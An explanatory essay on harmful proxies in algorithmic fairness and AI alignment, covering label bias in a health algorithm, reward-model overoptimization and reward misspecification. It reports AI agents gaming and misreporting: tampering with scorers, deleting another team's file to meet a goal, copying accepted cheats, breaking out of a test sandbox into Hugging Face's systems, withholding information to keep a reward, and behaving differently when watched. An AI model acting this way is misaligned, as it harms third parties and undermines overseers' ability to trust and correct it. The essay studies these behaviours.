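# Remedies for Harmful Proxies in Algorithmic Fairness and in AI Alignment

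## How a proxy does harm

Organizations use automated systems to rank loan applicants, choose patients for extra care and answer people's questions. They often want these systems to act on something nobody can measure directly, such as health need or the helpfulness of an answer, so they have the systems use a measurable stand-in, called a proxy. Harm follows when the proxy differs from what the organization wants. Algorithmic fairness studies automated decisions about people, particularly whether the errors fall harder on some groups than on others. AI alignment studies how to get AI systems, today mostly large language models and the agents that run on them, to do what their developers and users intend. Each field has its own remedies, but a few concepts apply to both.

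### Targets, proxies and optimization pressure

The target is what the people responsible for a system want it to predict or achieve. The proxy is the measurable quantity they use in place of the target. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising machine behaviour, gives the example of a cleaning robot. The target is what its owner wants, a clean house with everything where it belongs. If the designers use visible clutter as the proxy and reward the robot for reducing it, the robot can earn that reward by putting things in the wrong cabinets and under tables.

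In algorithmic fairness, the proxy is usually a label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. A bank might train a model on old loans, each labeled by whether the borrower repaid. Most labels are proxies. Arrests stand in for crimes, diagnoses for illnesses, and one well-known American algorithm used health spending as a proxy for health need.

In alignment the proxy is often a reward model. Developers have no formula for a helpful answer, so they show people pairs of answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then train a model to score answers in such a way that the scores predict those choices. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their scores s₁ and s₂:

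P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes two variants. In one, an AI judge replaces the people who compare answers. In the other, a program checks the output, for instance by running tests on code. A program's verdict is still a proxy, although it looks more objective than a person's. A program that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound derivation.

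Optimization pressure is how strongly a system selects for high proxy scores. A program that admits 3% of its applicants applies much more pressure than one that admits half. Likewise, choosing the better of two answers is weak selection, while choosing the best of 60,000 is very strong selection.

### The proxy as target plus error

For any one person or any one answer, it is possible to write

proxy = target + error

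Wang and colleagues use the same quantity with the sign reversed, and call the true reward minus the proxy reward the "proxy gap". Some error will always make the equation true, so the harm depends on how the error is distributed. If the error is lower on average for one group of people than for another, the system gives that group less than it should. This is label bias when the proxy is a label. If the error is very large in a few unusual cases, a system that searches hard for high scores will tend to find those cases, and the target can get worse while the proxy keeps improving. This is overoptimization. Either problem can occur without the other. Evidence of label bias comes from comparing groups, while evidence of overoptimization comes from comparing weak and strong selection.

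### When the error differs between groups

Label bias is error in the labels that favours one group over another, whereas random error that affects everyone alike is noise. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) models the recorded label as the true label plus a perturbation, and measures how far the label favours one of two groups by the difference between their average perturbations. A label can be noisy without being biased, or biased without being noisy, and *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) treats observed labels as both. The paper also separates label bias from bias in the inputs to a prediction. A lender that judges job stability by the number of days worked in the past three years will underrate women who took maternity leave, even if the repayment records it uses as labels are perfect.

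The group difference often comes from the institution that produced the records. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives examples from policing and medicine. Police make more arrests in poorer neighbourhoods, which biases crime data against Black Americans. People who have poor access to doctors or receive substandard care get fewer diagnoses, so their medical records understate how ill they are.

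An invented example shows how much harm a moderate error in a proxy can do. A care program has 300 places for a population of 10,000, enough for 3% of them. Half the population is in group A and half in group B. Need for care is normally distributed in both groups, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy equals need in group A but need minus 0.5 in group B, perhaps because people in B see doctors less often and so have less information in their medical records. The program gives its places to the people with the highest proxy scores.

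The cutoff that fills 300 places is a proxy score of about 1.69. People in group A get in if their need is above 1.69, as it is for 228 of them (4.6%). People in group B get in only if their need is above 2.19, as it is for 72 of them (1.4%). Group B therefore gets about 24% of the places. If the program could select on need itself, the cutoff would be 1.88 for everyone and each group would get 150 places. Selecting on the proxy instead admits 78 people in A whose need is between 1.69 and 1.88, and excludes 78 people in B whose need for care is greater, between 1.88 and 2.19.

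The shift of half a standard deviation costs group B half its places because the program selects from the tail of the distribution. A normal curve falls away faster and faster as it moves from its center. Someone in B with proxy score x has need x + 0.5, and so sits further out on the curve than someone in A with the same score. Dividing one density by the other gives the number of people in B for each person in A at that score:

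B/A = e^−(x/2 + 1/8)

At a proxy score of 0, there are 88 people from B for every 100 from A. At a score of 1 there are 54, at 2 there are 32, and at 3 there are 20. The error is 0.5 at every level of need, but the ratio of B to A falls as the score rises. If the program had places for 0.3% of the population, B's share of them would drop to about 17%. Selecting more people would narrow the gap.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this kind of harm. In the example, the correlation between proxy and need across the whole population is 0.97, so someone who checked only that figure would probably call the proxy excellent.

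The program in the example ranks people by the proxy directly. More often, a model predicts the label from other information, and the label's error carries over to the predictions only to the extent that this information reveals a person's group. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* analyzes this for pairs of applications that differ only in whether they present the applicant as a man or a woman, for example through the name and the pronouns in reference letters. The gap between the model's two predictions depends on the difference in average label error between men and women and on how strongly the application signals gender. It also depends on any gap that would remain if the labels were correct, so unbiased labels do not guarantee equal treatment of otherwise identical applications.

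### When strong selection finds the error

Now suppose that there are no groups and that the error averages zero. Selection can still disappoint, because a high proxy score may reflect a high value of the target or a lucky error, and usually reflects some of both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the simplest case, in which the target X and the error Z are independent and both follow normal distributions:

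E[X | proxy = p] = E[X] + (p − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The left side is the average value of the target among cases whose proxy score is p. E stands for an average and Var for a variance, a measure of spread. If the target and the error have equal variance, the fraction on the right is one half, so an answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy can be expected to be only 2 points above average on the target. The expected target value still rises with the proxy, however strong the selection. For it to fall, the error has to be less well behaved than in this case.

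That can happen through rare, large errors. Suppose one answer in 10,000 has a quirk that earns it an undeserved top score from the reward model. Someone who picks the higher-scoring of two answers will get such an answer about once in 5,000 tries, while someone who uses the same reward model to pick the highest-scoring of 60,000 will get one more than 99% of the time.

The general idea goes by the name of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." ("Target" in that sentence means the thing people aim at, which is the proxy in the vocabulary used here.) Gao and colleagues trace the modern wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and the main ideas to Donald Campbell in 1969 and to Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. They also take up a division of the law into four variants by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and apply it to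 reward models:

- Regressional: selection picks up noise along with the target, as in the formula above.
- Extremal: selection moves into territory where the proxy no longer tracks the target. Longer answers may have been better throughout the reward model's training data, and the reward model then goes on favouring length after extra length has stopped helping.
- Causal: the proxy relies on a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative.
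- Adversarial: the system actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 too weak for this, and warned that their results might break down once models were capable of it.

Their own contribution was to measure the rise and fall. Doing so with human judges would have taken a very large number of comparisons, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans. Its scores, which they called gold scores, counted as the target. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. These smaller models were the proxies. Then they optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. They did this in two ways. In best-of-n selection the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement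 learning, repeated updates to the language model make high-scoring answers more likely. The gold scores followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold score, on a scale where the language model scores 0 before optimization. d measures how far optimization has moved the model from its starting point, and is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is the average, over answers the optimized model writes, of the logarithm of the probability that model gives the answer divided by the probability the initial model gives it. It is zero for identical models and grows as the optimized model favours answers that the initial model would rarely have written. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. The constants α and β are fitted to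 data separately for each method. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score climbs and β sets how fast overoptimization reduces the gain.

Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond these distances, the model scores worse than it did before optimization. Regressional noise cannot produce such a fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to extremal failures. The coefficient β shrank steadily as the proxy reward models got larger.

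The best-of-n curve passed a demanding test, predicting results up to n = 60,000 after the researchers had chosen its form using data only up to n = 1,000. The reinforcement learning curve is less reliable. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be right near the start. The two methods also cannot be compared fairly by d, because reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same improvement. The largest gap in the evidence is that the experiment uses a model in place of human judges, so it leaves out part of the problem developers face, namely every case in which human judges prefer an answer that only looks good.

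Later work has supported the curve's general shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also considered the amount of preference data. In its experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of humans, the achievable gain grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, more optimization gains nothing and may do harm. More data raises the maximum gain very slowly. Taken literally, the formula means that doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would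 take a trillion comparisons.

### Errors in rewards that people write

A reward model's errors come from its data and training, but when designers write the reward by hand, the errors start with their choice of what to measure. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts these choices into three kinds and illustrates each with an example from road traffic.

In misweighting, the proxy contains the right considerations in the wrong proportions. A city that wants short commutes and low carbon emissions may penalize hard acceleration too lightly and get more emissions than it wanted. In ontological misspecification, the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average vehicle speed in place of average commute time. In scope misspecification, the proxy covers only part of the domain. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways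 may push congestion onto local streets.

Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies into four simulations, covering traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. They trained agents of different sizes on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. By their count, the true reward fell as agents got larger for five of the nine proxies. In four of those five, the drop was sudden, as larger agents switched to a different kind of behaviour.

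The clearest case is a highway merge, where the proxy was average speed and the target included short commutes. Smaller agents merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed the traffic there a little. Larger agents stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the cars already on the highway greatly outnumbered the ones waiting, but it made the average commute much longer, because the cars on the ramp were stuck. This is reward hacking, behaviour that earns a high proxy score in a way the designers would not endorse. No one could have predicted it from the smaller agents' scores.

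Gao and colleagues saw no such effect of size. A language model with 6 billion parameters overoptimized about as much as one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance from its starting point. The two findings are probably compatible, because Gao's language models had already learned reasonable behaviour from human demonstrations, while Pan's agents learned their behaviour from the proxy, and a larger agent had more strategies it could use. Gao and colleagues also tried only two sizes, so their result is weak evidence that capability does not matter.

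### Reward hacking in current models

Reward hacking remains common in some commercial AI agents and rare in others. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the highest rate, 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The same report gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

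In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. This freed the space, so by that measure the agent had done its job. Each variant was repeated five times, so the individual cheating rates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences near the top of the ranking therefore mean little, but sampling error cannot account for a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Readers cannot tell from the rates what the developers did differently.

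Cheating rates also depend on what the agents learn about how their work will be judged. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six leading models. When the instructions stated that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

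A proxy can harm people who had no part in choosing it. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. InternetUA reports that the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

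## Whether the two fields face the same problem

A biased loan label and a hacked reward both fit the equation proxy = target + error, and some researchers conclude that fairness and alignment are one subject. Others accept the equation but think it leaves out most of what goes wrong. The disagreement matters in practice because, unless the failures have similar causes, a remedy's success in one field is no reason to expect it to work in the other.

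### The case for a single problem

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a reward function to a contract in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 seems complete, but it omits what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Between people, law and custom fill such gaps. Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons. Designers cannot think of every situation, they leave things out to save effort, and they cannot yet turn everything they care about into something a machine can learn. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore expect misspecified rewards to be "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They count a system as misaligned whenever it acts on a reward that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. By that definition, problems of fairness and bias are "fundamentally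 alignment problems". For example, an employer may want to choose applicants by ability and ignore gender and race, while the hiring model pursues a simpler goal.

Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, also treat the two fields' problems as related. They describe biased algorithms in courts, hospitals and face analysis as cases of "social value misalignment", and discuss reward hacking and highly advanced AI in the same terms. In their view, injustice and unintended consequences are old problems of technology, but AI adds autonomy, so a system may reach its goal in a way its designers never considered. They also think alignment research can learn from fairness research, because most technical work on alignment imagines one person instructing one system, whereas a biased algorithm affects many people who hold different values and may have had no say in it.

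*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) likewise defines misalignment as the gap between a model's proxy and what people want, and finds the same difficulty in classification, code generation and autonomous driving.

Broad definitions make it easy to agree that the two fields face the same problem. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns that if every harmful outcome counts as evidence of misalignment, "misalignment" becomes a catch-all explanation that no test could refute. A claim of misalignment is testable only if someone specifies the target in advance, and Großmann uses work on bias to show how hard that is. Researchers who wanted to remove gender stereotypes from a language model's word associations deleted the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". To do this, they had to judge which associations are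 harmful. Both fields face this difficulty, and better measurement does not remove it.

### Faults in institutions

Many researchers in AI ethics, which includes most fairness work, agree that proxies cause harm but mainly blame the organizations that use them. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) took three categories from an influential 2016 list of safety problems and looked for real events that matched them.

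In two fatal crashes involving automated driving, a safety mechanism existed but people did not use it. In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify a pedestrian who was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved, but rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In the other crash, two years earlier, the driver of a Tesla could override the autopilot but had come to rely on it too heavily to be ready to do so.

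In a third case, Netflix's interests conflicted with its subscribers'. The company released their viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, and subscribers sued over their privacy. A more accurate proxy for what Netflix wanted would not have protected them. Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety research should drop its "assumption of benevolent designer intent" and ask who has the power to set a system's goals. Dobbe (2025) made a similar criticism of the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence written for governments, in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*.

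Raji and Dobbe's evidence is a handful of cases that they selected, and one of them is an ordinary proxy failure. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson that recommended cancer treatments. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it relied on official guidelines and journal articles. Its recommendations were often too general to help doctors. When evidence from very few patients led to a new drug treatment for some lung cancers, Watson could not adapt its recommendations. Institutional and technical causes can also occur together, and in Uber's case the software did fail to recognize a pedestrian. Still, the cases show that a sound technical remedy can fail because the people in charge have little reason to use it.

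*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) takes a middle position. It divides alignment into problems of objectives, information, and principals, meaning the people on whose behalf a system acts. Proxies cause problems with objectives at every stage, from the choice of task to the data for the final test. Including principals makes the question of whose interests count part of alignment. This accommodates much of the critics' objection, but it also gives alignment researchers a problem they cannot solve by improving a reward model.

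### Whether proxies lead to catastrophe

The sharpest disagreement is about existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021 in which a product sold as AI, or as data-driven, did harm by failing to work. Michigan's MiDAS system, for example, wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. Brian Russell, one of those accused, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. With such products on the market, Raji and colleagues called fears of losing control of AI "extremely premature". These fears rest on the assumption that the industry can build systems to carry out any clearly stated objective.

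In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres trace the aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly everything people can, to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. TESCREAL is their acronym for a group of beliefs common in Silicon Valley, including transhumanism. They argue that the pursuit of AGI harms marginalized groups and centralizes power, and that talk of "safety" helps its builders avoid accountability.

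Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether the label explains anything. The label covers both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants AI research paused indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, though the two agree on very little. The history of an idea is also poor evidence about whether a capable system would pursue a faulty objective to disaster. Gebru and Torres's practical advice does not depend on that history. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because developers can write safety protocols for those and a system meant to do anything is much harder to test.

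A related complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls existential risk speculative and describes lost jobs, bias and concentrated computing power as urgent. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the complaint into its premises, including the claim that such talk increases hype and investment, and examines whether the talk has the claimed effects. The paper finds the argument weak, partly because many people who worry about extinction also worry about present harms, which strengthens the case for oversight now. But it accepts that abstract talk of future systems could distract people if that talk explicitly plays down current harms.

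The alignment side replies that greater capability changes the kind of failure. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, concede that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually fix them by changing the objective. Their concern is a very capable agent with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. They compare its performance with two baselines:

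- An agent chooses its behaviour knowing nothing about the world or about what people want. A robot with an untrained neural network is an example. It falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little damage.
- An agent understands the world very well and maximizes an arbitrary objective. It would rearrange the world to suit that objective, and the result would probably be far worse than the robot on the floor.

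They call an outcome catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two levels. A real proxy is better than an arbitrary objective because it carries some information about the true reward. Under their conditions, however, a sufficiently capable agent still ends up below the threshold unless the proxy carries an impractically large amount. If the designer conveys preferences in a message of k bits, such as a set of human choices between answers, then

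I(r*; r̂) ≤ k

where r* is the true reward, r̂ is the proxy, and I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one reveals about the other. A safe proxy would therefore need an enormous message. Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results.

The theorem assumes that maximizing an arbitrary objective ends much worse than acting at random, that the agent knows its environment and optimizes fully, and that the objective never changes. In practice, developers revise objectives, and language models are first trained to imitate human writing. The theorem describes how a catastrophe could happen, but it does not show how close any existing system is to one.

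Marklund and colleagues agree with Raji and colleagues that an incompetent system will not take over anything. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent at an electricity company, which would struggle even to get a software change accepted if it acted at random. The disagreement is therefore largely about how capable AI systems are, and Raji and colleagues' assessment from 2022 is out of date. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The AI agents involved were capable enough to break into another company's systems. They recognized that nobody had intended them to attack the company, but carried on. One of them reasoned that the task was impossible and that its peers were attacking too. The attack also weakens the case made in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, which was sceptical partly because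 strategic misalignment had not appeared in 60 years of AI research.

None of this makes extinction likely, and products that do not work still hurt people. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) recognized that danger and reprinted what appears to be Raji and colleagues' taxonomy of functionality failures. Greater capability also does not rebut the argument about power. The ethics statement of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes the view that the most urgent harms come from powerful states and companies deliberately deploying AI, for example for surveillance or military purposes. Such systems do what their owners want, and a better proxy would make them do it more effectively.

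### Whether fairness remedies are worth exporting

Even if the problems are alike, alignment researchers would gain little from remedies that have not worked. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026), a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, judges the fairness movement to have been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm from automated decisions. He credits it with some successes, including Amazon scrapping a résumé screener that was biased against women, Facebook changing how it delivers advertisements, and a British police force altering a tool that flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He thinks such cases are rare because discrimination by an algorithm is seldom the root of the problem, and he identifies three other causes.

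In some cases the institution is broken. Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but a tool that scores people at random could pass one, because it would treat every group equally badly. As far as Narayanan knows, no vendor has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf behind a candidate in a video, one tool gave the candidate a much higher score. Narayanan suspects that employers use these products partly to avoid admitting that they do not know how to choose people, a problem that fixing the software's bias would not solve.

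In other cases people have no way to appeal. Governments have used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud, often based on flawed data. One such scandal led the Dutch cabinet to resign. Organizations resist adding appeals because appeals need staff, and reducing staff costs was a major reason to automate.

The remaining cases involve political disagreement. In 2016, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a neighbourhood where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it chose neighbourhoods by cost and efficiency. A formula for fairness can't settle how far a company should compensate for a history of segregation, which is a political question.

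Narayanan also argues that an algorithm's statistics reveal little about what happens to people. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Within each county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups. An audit of the scores alone would have missed the overall difference, which arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban areas.

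Narayanan bases his verdict on examples, mostly American, and does not estimate how much harm there would have been without the movement. He also admits it is hard to test whether small improvements delay deeper reform. His criticism applies most strongly to one remedy, adjusting or auditing a model until its error rates or selection rates look equal. He is much less critical of appeals and other procedural protections, whose problem is that few organizations provide them. A developer that copied only the bias audit would therefore copy one of the weaker parts of fairness practice.

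### How little the fields borrow from each other

The two fields have made little attempt to exchange ideas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety. They had a language model score each paper on how directly it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The model scored 95.4% of the papers low on both measures, which the study classed as disengagement. Of the other 163 papers, 72 combined ideas without discussing the other field's positions in depth, 59 did both, and 32 engaged mainly to reject the other side. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to engage mainly to reject the other side.

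A paper can count as disengaged without being hostile to the other field. It may address a narrow technical question that gives it no reason to mention that field. The scoring is also imperfect. The researchers' own scores agreed only moderately with the model's at first, and agreement improved after the researchers read the model's reasoning and revised some of their scores. But even if the model had missed half of the engaged papers, the main result would hold, because over 90% of papers would still be disengaged.

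The study also found that participatory methods, which involve affected people in designing a system, appear in ethics research but are almost absent from safety research. The two fields overlap most in work on learning human values. Reward modelling comes up in about 25% of papers that engage with the other field and combine ideas from both, and in 38% of papers that reject the other field, but in only 10% of papers that don't engage with it. In the first group, researchers use safety methods to address ethical questions, such as whose values a model should follow, while in the second they doubt that contested values can form a single target. No paper in either group deals with technical robustness.

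Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found a similar divide in co-authorship. In 6,442 papers from 12 conferences, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. The separation is less complete than these figures suggest, because 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. Still, given the divide both studies found, most remedies have not been tested directly in the other field, so anyone judging whether one would transfer has to reason from the conditions that make it work.

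### Five questions for judging transfer

Correcting a proxy requires a second measure of the target to compare it with. An employer can check hiring scores against later job performance, if the vendor allows it. Gao and colleagues could detect overoptimization because their experiment had a gold score. A developer whose judges cannot tell a sound answer from a persuasive one lacks such a measure.

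An AI agent may behave differently when it is being checked, whereas an ordinary credit model gives the same score to the same application whether a customer or an auditor submits it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a system that expects people to rewrite its reward might withhold information to keep the reward it has. Großmann cites evidence that monitoring becomes less reliable when agents know they are being watched. He also cites an experiment in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety tests, which suggests that awareness of testing can make a model look safer than it is. Companies can react to checks too, for instance by inviting audits of bias and refusing audits of validity.

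In both fields, remedies that begin with a complaint don't help people who don't know they were harmed. Russell knew that Michigan had accused him of fraud, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that software misjudged the interview, and only an investigation revealed the racial pattern in Amazon's delivery areas. Someone who acts on a chatbot's confidently worded mistake may not find out either.

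The harms differ in how far they can be undone. An employer can reconsider an application. Michigan could clear Russell's name, but it could not give him back the two years. Appeals and corrections work best when mistakes are reversible and the institution still exists to fix them. They do not protect against the kind of catastrophe that Marklund and colleagues describe, which a remedy would have to prevent.

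Those who control a target do not always want to correct it. A hospital that wants to find its sickest patients has more reason to welcome a better label than an employer that values hiring software for its low cost and legal cover. Technical alignment methods usually assume that the developer wants the system to behave well. That is plausible when reward hacking spoils a product that customers pay for, but less so when the harm falls on outsiders, as it did for Netflix's subscribers. If whoever controls the target doesn't want to correct it, a remedy needs someone with the power to impose it, such as a regulator or a court.

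## Changing the label or the reward model

The most direct remedy for a harmful proxy is to replace it with a better one. Developers can train a predictive model on a different label, or build a more accurate reward model for a language model. The best-documented attempt involved the American health algorithm that used spending as a proxy for need.

### An algorithm that predicted spending

Many American health systems run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients with the greatest needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used products. They worked with a large academic hospital and had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the label it was trained to predict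 and the patients' later health records. Outside researchers usually see only a commercial algorithm's outputs.

The sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015, all insured. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict how much their care would cost the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for its program. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who decided whether the program would help.

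At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia. Based on earlier research, the difference in long-term blood sugar alone implies a 30% difference in mortality.

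The scores nevertheless passed a standard check for bias. A score R is calibrated across two groups for an outcome Y if people with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

The equation nearly held when Y was cost but failed badly when Y was health. At the median score, Black patients went on to incur costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Comparing the predictions only with the cost label would therefore have revealed almost nothing wrong.

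The two results are compatible because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They had less inpatient surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, the demands of work and child care, discrimination, and distrust of doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned a Black doctor accepted more preventive care. Given this gap in spending, a model that predicts cost accurately has to underestimate Black patients' needs. More data or a better learning method would only have made its cost predictions more accurate.

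To measure how the gap affected admissions, the researchers simulated the program without it. They compared white patients just above the cutoff with Black patients just below it, and gave the place to the Black patient whenever that patient had more chronic conditions. They continued until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase shows how large the gap was, but a new model could not be expected to reach 46.5%, because the simulation used conditions that patients had after the algorithm scored them.

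### What different labels would have done

In a more realistic test, the researchers used two thirds of the data to train three models in the same way, each on a different label: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions active during the year. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest in the remaining third.

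| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, but that group accounted for about a quarter less of total spending. How much the lower share of spending matters depends on what the program is for. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that such programs do not lower costs overall, because they mostly prevent medical crises while raising some other spending, such as on primary care. A hospital that wants to prevent expensive crises therefore has a good argument for the avoidable-cost label, which also selects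 one and a half times as many Black patients as total cost does.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same problem. Black patients in this group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together, the researchers and the manufacturer tried a new label, an index combining health with cost, and changed nothing else about the model. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

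That figure probably overstates the improvement. The count of chronic conditions comes from medical records, and people with poor access to doctors get fewer diagnoses. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap was larger than 48,772 before the change and 7,758 after it. The new label is much better than the old one, but it is still a proxy.

### What doctors corrected, and what reached patients

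The paper does not name the manufacturer. Wyden (2024), in a statement as chair of the US Senate Finance Committee, identified it as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. Morse, in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, reports that Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading", arguing that health systems use much more than cost to select patients. In PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*, an Optum spokesman said such tools should never replace a doctor's expertise.

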